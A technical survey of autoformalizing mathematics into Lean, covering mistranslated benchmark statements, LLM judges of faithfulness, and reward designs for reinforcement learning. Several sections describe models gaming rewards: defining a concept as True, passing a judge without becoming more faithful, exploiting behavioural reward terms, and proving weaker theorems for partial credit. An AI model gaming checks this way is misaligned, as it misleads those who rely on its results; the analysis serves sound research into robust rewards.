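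For example, one problem defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for t between 1 and 6 and asks when P is 160. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version makes t a natural number, so 4 − 24 becomes 0, P comes to 180, and the correct answer is false. In another problem, 5 is the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9. If Lean treats these numbers as natural numbers, it rounds each fraction down, so 1/2 becomes 0 and the smallest n that works is 9.

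A translator who forgets to exclude zero from a rule about division can end up with a theorem that is false or that covers a case where the rule should have no meaning. The rule x / x = 1 fails at x = 0, because Lean computes 0 / 0 as 0. The rule 1 / (1 / x) = x holds for every real x in Lean, including 0, although on paper 1 / 0 is undefined.

The wrong domain can do more damage than a wrong value. One problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, describes a sequence in which, for every positive whole number n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides the nth term. The Lean version lets n range over ℕ, which includes zero. Mathlib lists no divisors for 0, so at n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore requires 0 = 1, and since no sequence can satisfy it, any conclusion follows.

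### Contradictory hypotheses and empty definitions

A theorem whose hypotheses can never all hold is called vacuous. An earlier version of CombiBench contained one about an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. To express "minimal", the translator wrote that no number smaller than N is a period of the word. But under Lean's definition 0 is always a period, since shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so the hypotheses could never all hold. A model derived False from this contradiction and so proved the theorem without doing any combinatorics. Excluding 0 would have fixed the statement, which CombiBench has since corrected.

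A theorem can also lose its intended meaning because of a definition outside it. In one of Porto's files, a model had to define congruent numbers, which are the areas of right triangles with rational sides, but it wrote `def CongruentNumber := True`. A theorem that uses this definition can have the right name and form but have nothing to do with triangles. A judge that sees only the final theorem could not detect this.

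### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for faults in five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench (325 problems). Including forks, which are modified copies that other people maintain, they checked 13 versions with 10,318 entries in total. Their static checkers, Lean programs that inspect each statement without trying to prove it in full, produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate of a defect.

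Most of the findings are warnings about arithmetic. For a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, a checker uses Lean's tactics to try to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses. For a division, it uses them to try to prove that the divisor isn't zero. If the attempt fails, the checker reports the expression. Possible division by zero accounts for 1,518 findings and subtraction of natural numbers for 796.

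A warning means only that the tactics found no safeguard. The condition may still hold, either because of facts the tactics could not derive or because it is built into a type, such as a type of positive real numbers. The team labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found 13 false alarms.

The counterexample checker looks for values that satisfy all the hypotheses but make the conclusion false. It enumerates small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10 or short lists, and uses `decide` and `native_decide` to compute whether the statement holds. It found a counterexample 79 times, each time proving the statement false. Finding none proves very little, because a counterexample may lie outside the range and many statements have no small finite cases to try. A counterexample to version B consists of a set of real numbers and a function, so this checker probably can't find one, although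 a general prover could.

The vacuity checker ignores the conclusion and tries to derive False from the hypotheses. It uses `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, and `simp`, which simplifies expressions. These tactics easily find contradictions such as x < 0 and x > 0, but they can miss ones that require a clever argument. No program can find every contradiction, because Lean hypotheses can express questions that no algorithm can decide.

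The certificates also cover different kinds of fault. Half of them, 199, are for axioms declared in ProverBench files. One of these axioms is that −a / (1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1. This is true, but the file assumes it without proof. Such a file needs repair, although the certificate does not show a mistranslation.

These counts are not error rates, because one statement can trigger several checkers and appear in several forks. Two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements, split differently into training and test problems, and each adds 74 findings to the total. FormalMath also appears twice, once in full and once as a selection of 425 problems.

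The audit shows that faults can distort scores in both directions. Two provers solved none of 20 problems that were unprovable as written. After the team corrected the problems, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores, and pass rates fell when the team tested provers on a repaired version of ProofNet.

Neither the counterexample checker nor the vacuity checker would flag version C, since it is true and its hypotheses can hold. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 unfaithful ones, even though human experts review every contribution. Only four of the 14 were unprovable as stated. Of the other ten, seven had shifted slightly in meaning but remained at least as hard, and three were weaker than the source. A prover could succeed on any of those ten without revealing the error.

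### Why another type check would not help

No type check can test faithfulness, because it examines only the Lean statement, not the source. Comparing that statement with a second Lean translation of the source can miss errors, because both translations might be wrong in the same way. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out that translating the Lean back into English does not avoid the problem either, because somebody must then check that translation.

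Each time Porto fixed one kind of failure in his system for translating sources into Lean, another got through. At first, the system accepted any file that compiled, and the first five outputs were empty. He then required at least one real declaration, and a model wrote the definition of congruent numbers as True. After he changed the prompt to discourage this, the model defined the numbers correctly but left out the theorem. Porto concludes that people will always have to audit the translations, but his examples support the narrower claim that something has to read both the source and the Lean. Whether a language model can do this well enough is an empirical question.

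Bastounis and colleagues make the stronger theoretical claim that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program. Resolving ambiguities can be this hard because whether a phrase refers to anything can depend on a hard computation. For instance, "let k be the step at which this program stops" defines a number only if the program stops. Such results concern the worst case over all possible texts, so they rule out a perfect general method but do not show that a sentence like the one about maxima is hard to translate.

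If an expert has already written a correct Lean version of the sentence, both statements are formal, and Lean can check whether they are identical or whether a proof connects them. The collection *Formal Conjectures* has provided such trusted references for several major results. It already contained a formal statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, when mathematicians announced a counterexample in 2026. A proof against that statement confirmed the result, and nobody could have tailored the statement to the proof.

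The reference must be faithful too, so a person still has to compare it with the source once, and that check can also go wrong. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) describes an exercise about part of the harmonic series, which adds up fractions such as 1/2 and 1/3. The reference version gives the sum as n / (n + 2), which is a different quantity. Comparison with this reference would reject a correct translation of the exercise and accept one that repeated the mistake.

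A reference for a theorem also does not cover its proof. In 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean version of the theorem is the collection's own statement with only technical changes. But Bastounis and colleagues found that some intermediate results in the Lean proof differ from those in the written paper. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean estimate uses five, which makes it weaker. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but not the paper's version of that estimate.

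## How a learned judge grades meaning, and how often it errs

The judge in a two-part reward is usually a general-purpose language model with a written prompt. It receives the informal source and the Lean statement, but usually no reference translation. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), the judge must look for added or missing assumptions and for altered numbers, units, domains, quantifiers or definitions. The prompt also requires it to treat the problem and the code as data rather than instructions, because a translator could otherwise increase its reward by adding a comment that claims its output is faithful. The judge must not claim that Lean has checked anything, and it may answer "uncertain" if a diagram or definition is missing. A trainer then has to decide what reward to give for "uncertain". Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in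 *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, count an undecided point as a failure.

Some designs divide the grading into separate checks. *Mathesis* introduced LeanScorer, a judge that splits a problem into premises and conclusions, grades each part and combines the grades into one score. Xu and colleagues check separately whether each symbol denotes the right concept, whether each formal statement matches its sentence, and whether any claim in the source is missing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) uses two judges for outputs that include a proof. One sees the theorem without its proof, so a convincing proof cannot raise the grade of a wrong statement, and the other sees the proof without its theorem.

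### Turning the answer into a number

Two rates describe the mistakes of a judge that answers yes or no. Recall is the share of faithful outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unfaithful outputs that it rejects.

A judge can also give a grade, which the trainer compares with a threshold. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) uses whole-number grades from 0 to 10 and accepts those of 9 and above. A statement that compiles but lacks a key hypothesis should get 4 to 6, one with a noticeable mismatch 7 or 8, and one with at most a tiny mismatch 9 or 10. Raising a threshold generally improves specificity and lowers recall.

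Requiring several verdicts to agree has a similar effect. *Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) requires its judge to accept a statement four times out of four. If each verdict accepted a faithful statement with probability 0.95 and an unfaithful one with probability 0.2, four independent verdicts would all accept the faithful one 81% of the time and the unfaithful one 0.16% of the time. Repeated verdicts from one model are not independent, so requiring agreement lowers both acceptance rates by less than this.

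A finer score is available from the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible grade just before it writes one. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, take the average of the grades 1 to 5, weighted by these probabilities:

E = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)

If P(3) = 0.4 and P(4) = 0.6, the expected score is 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6, although the judge would most likely write 4. Asking the judge to write "3.6" works less well, because a language model produces a decimal as several tokens, and no single token's probability reflects the model's confidence in the whole number. Ji and colleagues train their judge so that the expected score comes close to scores from human experts. They grade proof steps rather than translations, but the same calculation would work for grading a translation's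 faithfulness.

Expected scores would let GRPO learn from a group in which the judge writes the same score for every attempt. If the judge writes 4 for all eight attempts, every advantage is zero, but expected scores between 3.6 and 4.4 would still rank them. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it would enlarge meaningless differences of 0.01 as well as real ones. The probabilities also depend on the critique the judge writes before scoring. If the judge misses an error in its critique, the expected score can be high and appear confident.

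### Eight translators and two judges

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a statement compiles but fails a judge. They took 227 statements, none with an existing Lean version, from four university textbooks: 97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. They accepted an output if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded it at least 9.

Seven of the eight systems translated each statement in one attempt. The eighth was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could request a draft from the specialised translator Herald, look up names in Mathlib, search the web and read Lean's error messages. Three of the systems have results for only 217 statements.

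| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap, in points | Part of the gap due to translation errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
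| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 |

A poor translator can have a small gap. Kimina-Prover's gap is only 6.5 points because nearly nine in ten of its outputs fail to compile. More than half of those that do compile are wrong.

The last column uses human labels for the agent and a review by two newer language models for the other systems. For the agent, one expert examined a random sample of 70 accepted outputs and confirmed 67 (95.7%). Three reviewers, who did not see the judges' grades, examined all 67 rejected outputs that compiled, and a majority confirmed 54 of the rejections (80.6%). If the 95.7% rate holds for all 131 accepted outputs, about 125 were faithful and 6 were not. Since the judges also rejected 13 faithful outputs, their recall and specificity would both be roughly 90%.

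In one confirmed error, the source problem was to prove that a non-empty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the Lean hypotheses, which makes the Lean statement false. GPT-5.2 gave the statement 6 and Gemini gave it 10. The human reviewers also disagreed, giving it 10, 5 and 2. The judges also rejected some faithful outputs, including a statement about contractible spaces that every reviewer accepted and Gemini graded 5.

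The three reviewers also examined 59 outputs from Aristotle, a Lean system made by the company Harmonic. The rule agreed with their majority on 54 (91.5%). They confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections, and six of those 13 outputs had simply failed to compile. LeanScorer agreed with the majority on 45 of the 59. Its acceptances were nearly as reliable (the reviewers confirmed 36 of 39), but 11 of the 20 outputs it rejected were faithful. LeanScorer ran on DeepSeek-V3, an older model than either of the two judges, so the comparison doesn't show that splitting a problem into parts is a bad method.

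Human labels contain mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues later used Lean to show that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful outputs. One left out the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

### What compiler feedback does to meaning

To find the source of the agent's large gap, Zhang and colleagues ran it with every combination of its three aids: Herald's drafts, search and feedback from Lean. On average, feedback raised the share of outputs that compiled by 49.3 points and the share accepted by 27.2 points. Nearly half of the gain in compilation, 22.1 points, came from outputs that failed the test of meaning.

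| Outputs for 227 statements | No tools | Lean feedback only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compiled | 54 | 203 |
| Accepted | 45 | 127 |
| Compiled but rejected | 9 | 76 |

Feedback rarely spoiled a good translation. When the agent gained this tool, only eight statements lost an accepted output, while 90 gained one. Mostly, feedback turned outputs that failed Lean's type check into ones that passed, some faithful and some not. The software ended a run as soon as Lean reported success. The prompt included an instruction to check the meaning as well, but nothing enforced it. One output was supposed to state that a function sends every loop in a region of the complex plane to one that can shrink to a point. The Lean version only required some such loop to exist, which is always true.

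The judges accepted outputs from long repairs least often. With feedback available, they accepted 82.9% of outputs from runs of one or two steps and 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements also need more steps, so the length of the repair may not be the cause.

Adding search to feedback reduced the number of outputs that compiled but failed from 76 to 57, but barely changed the number accepted. An agent that can look up the right Mathlib definition has less need to try alternatives until one compiles.

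The incentive in this experiment is the same as in a reward for compiling, although no model was trained. A reward based only on the type check would have counted all 149 additional compiling outputs as progress, even though the number of compiling outputs that the judge rejected grew by 67.

### When the translator improves and the judge does not

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two translators released after GPT-5.2. Each model had one attempt per statement and no tools. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5's for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations. Across both models, it rejected 54 translations that had compiled.

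Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, reviewed these rejections, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its conclusions. They found four translation errors and attributed 32 of the other rejections to the judge, 11 to faults in the textbook statements, and seven to both. The review has two weaknesses. Opus assessed its own translations, and the same procedure caught only 47 of 57 outputs that people had labelled unfaithful. Correcting for that miss rate raises the estimate only to about five translation errors in the 54 rejections.

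Part of the finding does not depend on any reviewer. In nine pairs of outputs that Lean proved equivalent, GPT-5.2 accepted one output and rejected the other. The two outputs in one of these pairs had identical text, but the judge gave one a 10 and the other a 2.

The pattern follows from simple arithmetic. Let e be the share of compiling outputs that are unfaithful, r the judge's recall and s its specificity. The share of rejections that are correct is

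e·s / (e·s + (1 − e)(1 − r))

With r = s = 0.9 and 1,000 compiling outputs, this gives:

| Unfaithful outputs | Of these, rejected | Faithful outputs wrongly rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. As the translator improves, it produces fewer errors for the judge to find and more faithful outputs for the judge to reject by mistake.

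In GRPO, such mistakes have a large effect. If all eight attempts at a problem are faithful and the judge rejects one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over many problems. A judge with recall and specificity of 0.9 still gives faithful outputs a reward of 0.9 on average and unfaithful ones 0.1, so training would move in the right direction, though noisily.

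However, many of GPT-5.2's mistakes were systematic. When Zhang and colleagues had it grade each rejected output five more times, it still rejected 37 of the 50 that were not translation errors. Twenty of the 50 expressed the statement correctly but in an unusual way. A translator trained against this judge would learn to avoid such forms, whether or not they were the best choice in Lean. Giving the judge the relevant Mathlib definitions hardly helped. It accepted 11 of the 32 outputs in the "judge error" group instead of 10.

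GPT-5.2 also graded inconsistently when the source statement was false. Three textbook statements were false because they lacked a condition. Opus added the condition in its translations, while GPT-6 Astra translated the statements literally. GPT-5.2 rejected the repaired versions and gave the literal ones 10. For a fourth false statement, it accepted the repaired version and rejected the literal one. A trainer who wants translations to either preserve or repair mistakes would need to state that rule in the judge's prompt and test whether the judge follows it.

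### Training a judge and testing it

Researchers can also train a model specifically to judge. In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen models and collected 4,000 pairs of informal and formal statements, half of them correct, with feedback from human experts. They trained some of their judges with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the expert label and the answer had the required format, and 0 otherwise.

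Their test set, CriticLeanBench, has 250 correct and 250 incorrect pairs. The table compares one of their trained judges with its starting model, Qwen3-32B, and with other models of the time.

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 89.2% | 95.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-32B after CriticLean training | 87.0% | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 93.6% | 79.2% |
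| Qwen3-32B | 85.6% | 96.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 95.6% | 40.0% |

Training raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by only 1.4 points but made the model much stricter. It rejected 26 more of the 250 incorrect pairs, but also 19 more of the correct ones. Accuracy alone is a poor guide for choosing a judge, as GPT-4o accepted nearly every faithful statement but also 60% of the unfaithful ones.

These figures probably overstate how well the judges would do after a type check. Fifty of the incorrect pairs do not compile, and Lean would remove those before they reached the judge. If both judges rejected all 50, specificity on the other 200 was 82% for the trained judge and 69% for Qwen3-32B.

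*FormalRx* trained its judge on artificial errors. Claude Sonnet 4 altered correct Lean statements to introduce errors from a list of 28 types, and the researchers kept the versions that still compiled. From these examples, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to give a verdict, name the type of error, locate it and write a correction, which gives a translator more information than a single number.

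The judge's verdicts were 83.2% accurate on 7,030 held-out pairs. Its headline F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful statements it flags with the share of its flags that are right, was 0.88. About three quarters of the pairs are unfaithful, so a judge that flagged every pair would score about 0.86. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to flagging every pair. Its F1 score was 0.858, and it was no more accurate than a judge that flagged them all.

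Accuracy was lower on naturally occurring errors, which are a more telling test. It fell to 70.2% on ConsistencyCheck, which contains labelled pairs from miniF2F and ProofNet, and to 69.6% on EPLA. Judging by the published figures, about a third of the pairs in each set are unfaithful, so accepting every statement would score about 66% and 69%. The EPLA result is harder to interpret because the set's labels have known faults. LeanScorer scored higher on both sets, with 76.8% and 74.5%, although it had scored lower on the artificial errors, with 66.6%. A judge trained on one model's invented errors may therefore fail to recognise the errors that translators and human contributors make.

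Most test sets also consist of contest or undergraduate problems and contain no definitions. Patel, Arias and colleagues (*MathAtlas*, 2026) collected material from 103 graduate textbooks and labelled 200 machine translations of statements and definitions, all of which compile. They tested two of the CriticLean judges and GPT-5.2, and included examples from the same collection in GPT-5.2's prompt.

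| Judge | CriticLeanBench | Graduate definitions | Graduate statements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CriticLean, 14 billion parameters | 84.4% | 68.0% | 56.0% |
| CriticLean, 32 billion parameters | 86.4% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.0% | 86.0% | 80.0% |

The two CriticLean judges score almost the same on their own benchmark but differ by 19 points on graduate statements, where the smaller one does little better than chance. Patel and colleagues chose the larger one over GPT-5.2 to score their main experiments because GPT-5.2 was proprietary and expensive. A trainer faces the same choice on a larger scale, since reinforcement learning calls the judge for every attempt that compiles.

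### Agreement between judges

Adding a second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. In the CriticLeanBench table, QwQ-32B accepts 20.8% of unfaithful statements and Qwen3-32B accepts 24.8%. If their mistakes were independent, about 5% of unfaithful statements would pass both. If QwQ-32B made mistakes only where Qwen3-32B did, 20.8% would pass both, and adding Qwen3-32B to QwQ-32B would catch no further errors. Their separate accuracies are not enough to determine which case holds.

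Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini accepted 1,309 (98.7%) of the 1,326 outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted. In the expert's sample of 72 outputs accepted by GPT-5.2, three were unfaithful. As the second judge, Gemini accepted all three and rejected only two outputs, both faithful, though this sample is tiny. Two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake about a Mathlib definition. For example, one statement about infinite series used a Mathlib notion of convergence stricter than the source's. Both judges accepted it, as did two of the three human reviewers.

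Different judges also wrongly reject some of the same outputs. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the rejected outputs of the two newest translators, it rejected all four real errors but also 29 of 49 outputs that were not translation errors.

Xu and colleagues give a bound on what an additional check can do when a system keeps producing candidates until one passes. Let w be the share of problems for which the system returns a wrong answer that passes, and c the share for which it returns a correct one. With the new check, the wrong share w′ satisfies

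m·w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c·f

Here m is the share of previously returned wrong answers that the new check also accepts, and f is the share of previously returned correct answers that it rejects. If the second judge accepts every wrong answer that the first accepted, m is 1 and the new check cannot reduce the wrong share. It can increase that share, because rejecting a correct candidate makes the system continue to later candidates, and a wrong one may pass. With c = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the increase could reach six percentage points. The bound depends on how the second judge performs on outputs that the first accepted, which an ordinary test set does not measure.

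### Outputs optimised against the judge

Selecting outputs with a judge can improve accuracy. Peng and colleagues had people check translations of 50 contest problems. The translator got 38% right on its first attempt, 54% when it retried until the output compiled, and 84% when it retried until the output both compiled and passed their judge.

More retries also give a wrong output more chances to pass. Suppose a translator never gets a certain problem right, and the judge has the 85.6% specificity of the trained model above and gives independent verdicts. The chance that at least one of ten wrong attempts passes is then 1 − 0.856¹⁰, or 79%. The true figure may be lower, because attempts at the same problem often repeat the same error. Peng and colleagues allowed up to 200 attempts when they built a large dataset this way. Human reviewers found between 69% and 100% of the resulting statements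 correct, depending on the source of the problems.

Hirtz and colleagues fed the judge's criticisms back to the translator so that it could revise its output for up to five rounds. A separate judge, based on another model, then graded the final versions. Both scores cover 300 contest problems and count only outputs that compile.

| Feedback during revision | Accepted by the judge used for revision | Accepted by the separate judge |
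|---|---:|---:|
| Lean only | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Lean and the judge | 93.7% | 77.3% |

The first judge's approval rose by 19 points and the separate judge's by 2.3, probably because many revisions dealt with the first judge's objections without making the statement more faithful. The separate judge may also have been too strict, since it required four favourable verdicts out of four. Human labels would be needed to determine how much each explanation contributes. These changes occurred within five rounds and without updating the translator's weights, whereas reinforcement learning applies the same pressure over many updates.

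A judge's specificity is an average over the errors in its test set, and training changes which errors occur. Suppose a judge catches 95% of missing hypotheses but only 30% of misused definitions. If nine in ten errors are missing hypotheses, its specificity is 88.5%. Training makes the errors the judge catches less likely, so misused definitions might eventually make up eight in ten of the remaining errors. The specificity would then be 43%, although the judge had not changed. Hirtz and colleagues saw a milder difference of this kind with their own judge. It was 85.7% and 88.8% accurate on two public test sets, but it agreed with human experts 71.1% of the time on 45 drafts chosen to include many errors that Lean does not detect.

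## Ways to combine the gate and the judge in one reward

A trainer who has a type check and a judge must still decide what to pay an output that passes only one of them. Let V be Lean's verdict and J the judge's grade, as before. The usual rewards take one of three forms:

| Form | Reward |
|---|---|
| Product | V × J |
| Weighted sum | w·V + (1 − w)·J |
| Ladder | V × (a + (1 − a)·J) |

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the type check counts in the sum. The number a, also between 0 and 1, is the ladder's reward for compiling alone. Longer ladders have more steps, each with its own reward.

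If the judge answers only yes or no, the product rewards only outputs that pass both tests. The ladder also gives a small reward to a statement that compiles but fails the judge. The sum rewards such a statement too, and it is the only one of the three that can reward text Lean rejects, since it gives 1 − w for the judge's approval alone. A judge might well approve such text, for instance a readable statement that uses a plausible name for a definition Mathlib doesn't have.

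Even multiplying the gate by the judge's score can reward unfaithful outputs if the judge gives partial grades. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (Su, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) gives 0 to anything Lean rejects and otherwise uses a grade from 0 to 1. In one problem, S is a set of rational numbers such that, for every rational r, exactly one of "r is in S", "−r is in S" and "r = 0" holds. A model's translation required only that at least one of them holds. The translated statement is false because the set of all rationals satisfies its hypotheses but not its conclusion, yet the judge gave the translation 0.5.

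### One group of eight

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Four do not compile, although the judge would approve two of them. Three compile but are unfaithful, and the judge rejects them. One passes both tests. In the table, the sum gives one point for each test passed (twice the equal-weight sum), and the ladder gives 0.2 for compiling. Each cell shows the reward, then the group advantage.

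| Outputs | Number | Product | Sum | Ladder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do not compile, judge rejects | 2 | 0 (−0.38) | 0 (−1.46) | 0 (−0.63) |
| Do not compile, judge approves | 2 | 0 (−0.38) | 1 (+0.21) | 0 (−0.63) |
| Compile, judge rejects | 3 | 0 (−0.38) | 1 (+0.21) | 0.2 (0) |
| Compile, judge approves | 1 | 1 (+2.65) | 2 (+1.88) | 1 (+2.53) |

Under the product, the mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 − 0.125²) = 0.331. The passing output gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38.

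Under the sum, the eight rewards add up to 7, so the mean is 0.875. Their squares add up to 9, so the standard deviation is √(9/8 − 0.875²) = 0.599. An output with one point gets an advantage of (1 − 0.875) / 0.599 = +0.21. The correct output still gets the largest advantage, but training also makes five wrong outputs more likely, including the three that compile but are unfaithful.

Changing the weight does not solve this. In this group, outputs that compile but are unfaithful have a positive advantage whenever w is above 3/7 (about 0.43). Outputs that the judge approves but Lean rejects have a positive advantage whenever w is below 5/9 (about 0.56). Every weight therefore rewards at least one kind of failure, and weights between 0.43 and 0.56 reward both. The same happens in any group that contains both kinds of output and whose average reward is less than half the maximum.

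For the ladder, it depends on a. If f outputs fail to compile and s outputs pass both tests, a compiling but unfaithful output has a positive advantage when

a > s / (f + s)

Here that limit is 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.2, so the advantage in the table is exactly 0. If a were 0.5, the three unfaithful outputs would get +0.54 each.

With a yes-or-no judge, all three forms give the same advantages once every attempt compiles, because V then either adds the same amount to every reward or multiplies every reward by 1. So the choice of form matters most early in training and on problems that are hard to write in Lean.

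### Gating where reweighting failed

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes what a weighted-sum reward can do over a long training run on a different task. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The main term in the reward was F1, here a measure of overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Other terms rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text and penalised excessive, repeated or malformed searches.

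By step 1,000 the reward was about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with outputs hitting the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concludes that reweighting the reward only changes which behaviour the model exploits, because the model can still earn the behavioural terms of the reward without a correct answer.

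The replacement multiplies those terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·B

B is the total of the behavioural terms, and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. Good search habits add nothing to the reward when F1 is 0, because the gate is 0, and count at 73% of their value when F1 is 1. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. As a side effect, the formula also removes the penalties for a completely wrong answer, however many searches the model made.

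The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. In Verma's later tests of the reward's structure, a run without the gate performed worse but did not collapse, so the earlier collapse was not inevitable. A run with a constant in place of the gate performed worst, which is consistent with the claim about reweighting. All of these results come from one kind of agent, whose gate measures correctness against a known answer. A type check is a much weaker condition, so a trainer who wanted to add a bonus for short or readable Lean would have to multiply the bonus by V × J, not by V alone.

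Verma adds that the gate is "a fix for reward hacking, not for cold start". If almost no answer is correct, the gate almost never opens and the model gets nothing to learn from.

### When nothing passes

The product has the same problem. In a group where nothing passes, a translation with one misspelled name gives the model no more training signal than an empty file. Figures from Su and colleagues show how often this would happen. They sampled eight translations per problem from Qwen3-8B, before and after supervised training on 20,000 pairs of informal and formal statements. Gaokao-Formal contains problems from China's national college entrance examination. An output passed if it compiled and the judge scored it at least 0.7.

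| Problems | Supervised training | None of eight compiled | None of eight passed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gaokao-Formal | Before | 59.8% | 80.6% |
| Gaokao-Formal | After | 7.7% | 29.1% |
| PutnamBench | Before | 70.7% | 92.3% |
| PutnamBench | After | 34.4% | 65.8% |

If the reward were a yes-or-no product at that threshold, the untrained model would learn nothing from four in five Gaokao problems. Su and colleagues' graded judge helps with some of these problems, but not those where none of the model's outputs compile.

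**Supervised warm-up.** The table shows why most projects begin with supervised training. Su and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone raised the share of single attempts that passed on Gaokao-Formal from 10.2% to 28.1%. Supervised training alone raised it to 41.0%, and following that with reinforcement learning on new problems raised it to 51.4%. They ran each version once and used the same judge for training and evaluation.

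A supervised warm-up teaches the model to copy unfaithful pairs as readily as faithful ones, and no reward is applied at that stage to correct this. It can also leave too little to learn during reinforcement learning. When Su and colleagues reused the supervised problems for reinforcement learning, the result was 40.6%, no better than supervised training alone. They suggest that the model was already earning nearly the full reward on those problems, in which case the attempts in a group would differ little. They also offer the simpler explanation that new problems add variety.

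**Partial credit.** A ladder gives outputs that compile but are unfaithful a partial reward, a, so the model can learn from a group in which no output passes both checks. But if four outputs fail to compile and four compile but are unfaithful, the model learns only to write more outputs like the unfaithful four. Making a small does not help under standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the unfaithful outputs an advantage of +1 and the others −1 whether a is 0.5 or 0.01. An irrelevant statement that always compiles, such as 2 + 2 = 4, would earn this partial reward on every problem.

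*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses a long ladder of rewards to train a model that writes both a statement and its proof. It subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, because rewards vary little within most groups and dividing would amplify noise. It checks meaning by formally comparing the statement with a reference statement instead of using a learned judge.

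| Outcome | Statement does not match | Half matches | Matches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No usable file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| File does not compile | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Compiles, proof incomplete | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Compiles, proof complete | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1 |

"Half matches" means that the comparison could prove only one direction of the equivalence, so the statement may be weaker or stronger than the reference. In a group with four files that do not compile and four incomplete proofs of the wrong theorem, the files each get an advantage of −0.05 and the proofs each get +0.05. A single full solution grouped with seven files that do not compile gets about +0.83, so small rewards keep a small effect.

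Jana and colleagues write that matching the theorem should outweigh completing the proof, and an unfinished proof of the right theorem does earn more (0.50) than a finished proof of the wrong one (0.30). But a finished proof of a half-matching theorem earns 0.60, so when the full problem is too hard, the model can gain by proving a weaker version. Although the system's overall results are strong, the main comparisons vary the harness and the training stages, so they do not isolate the effect of the ladder.

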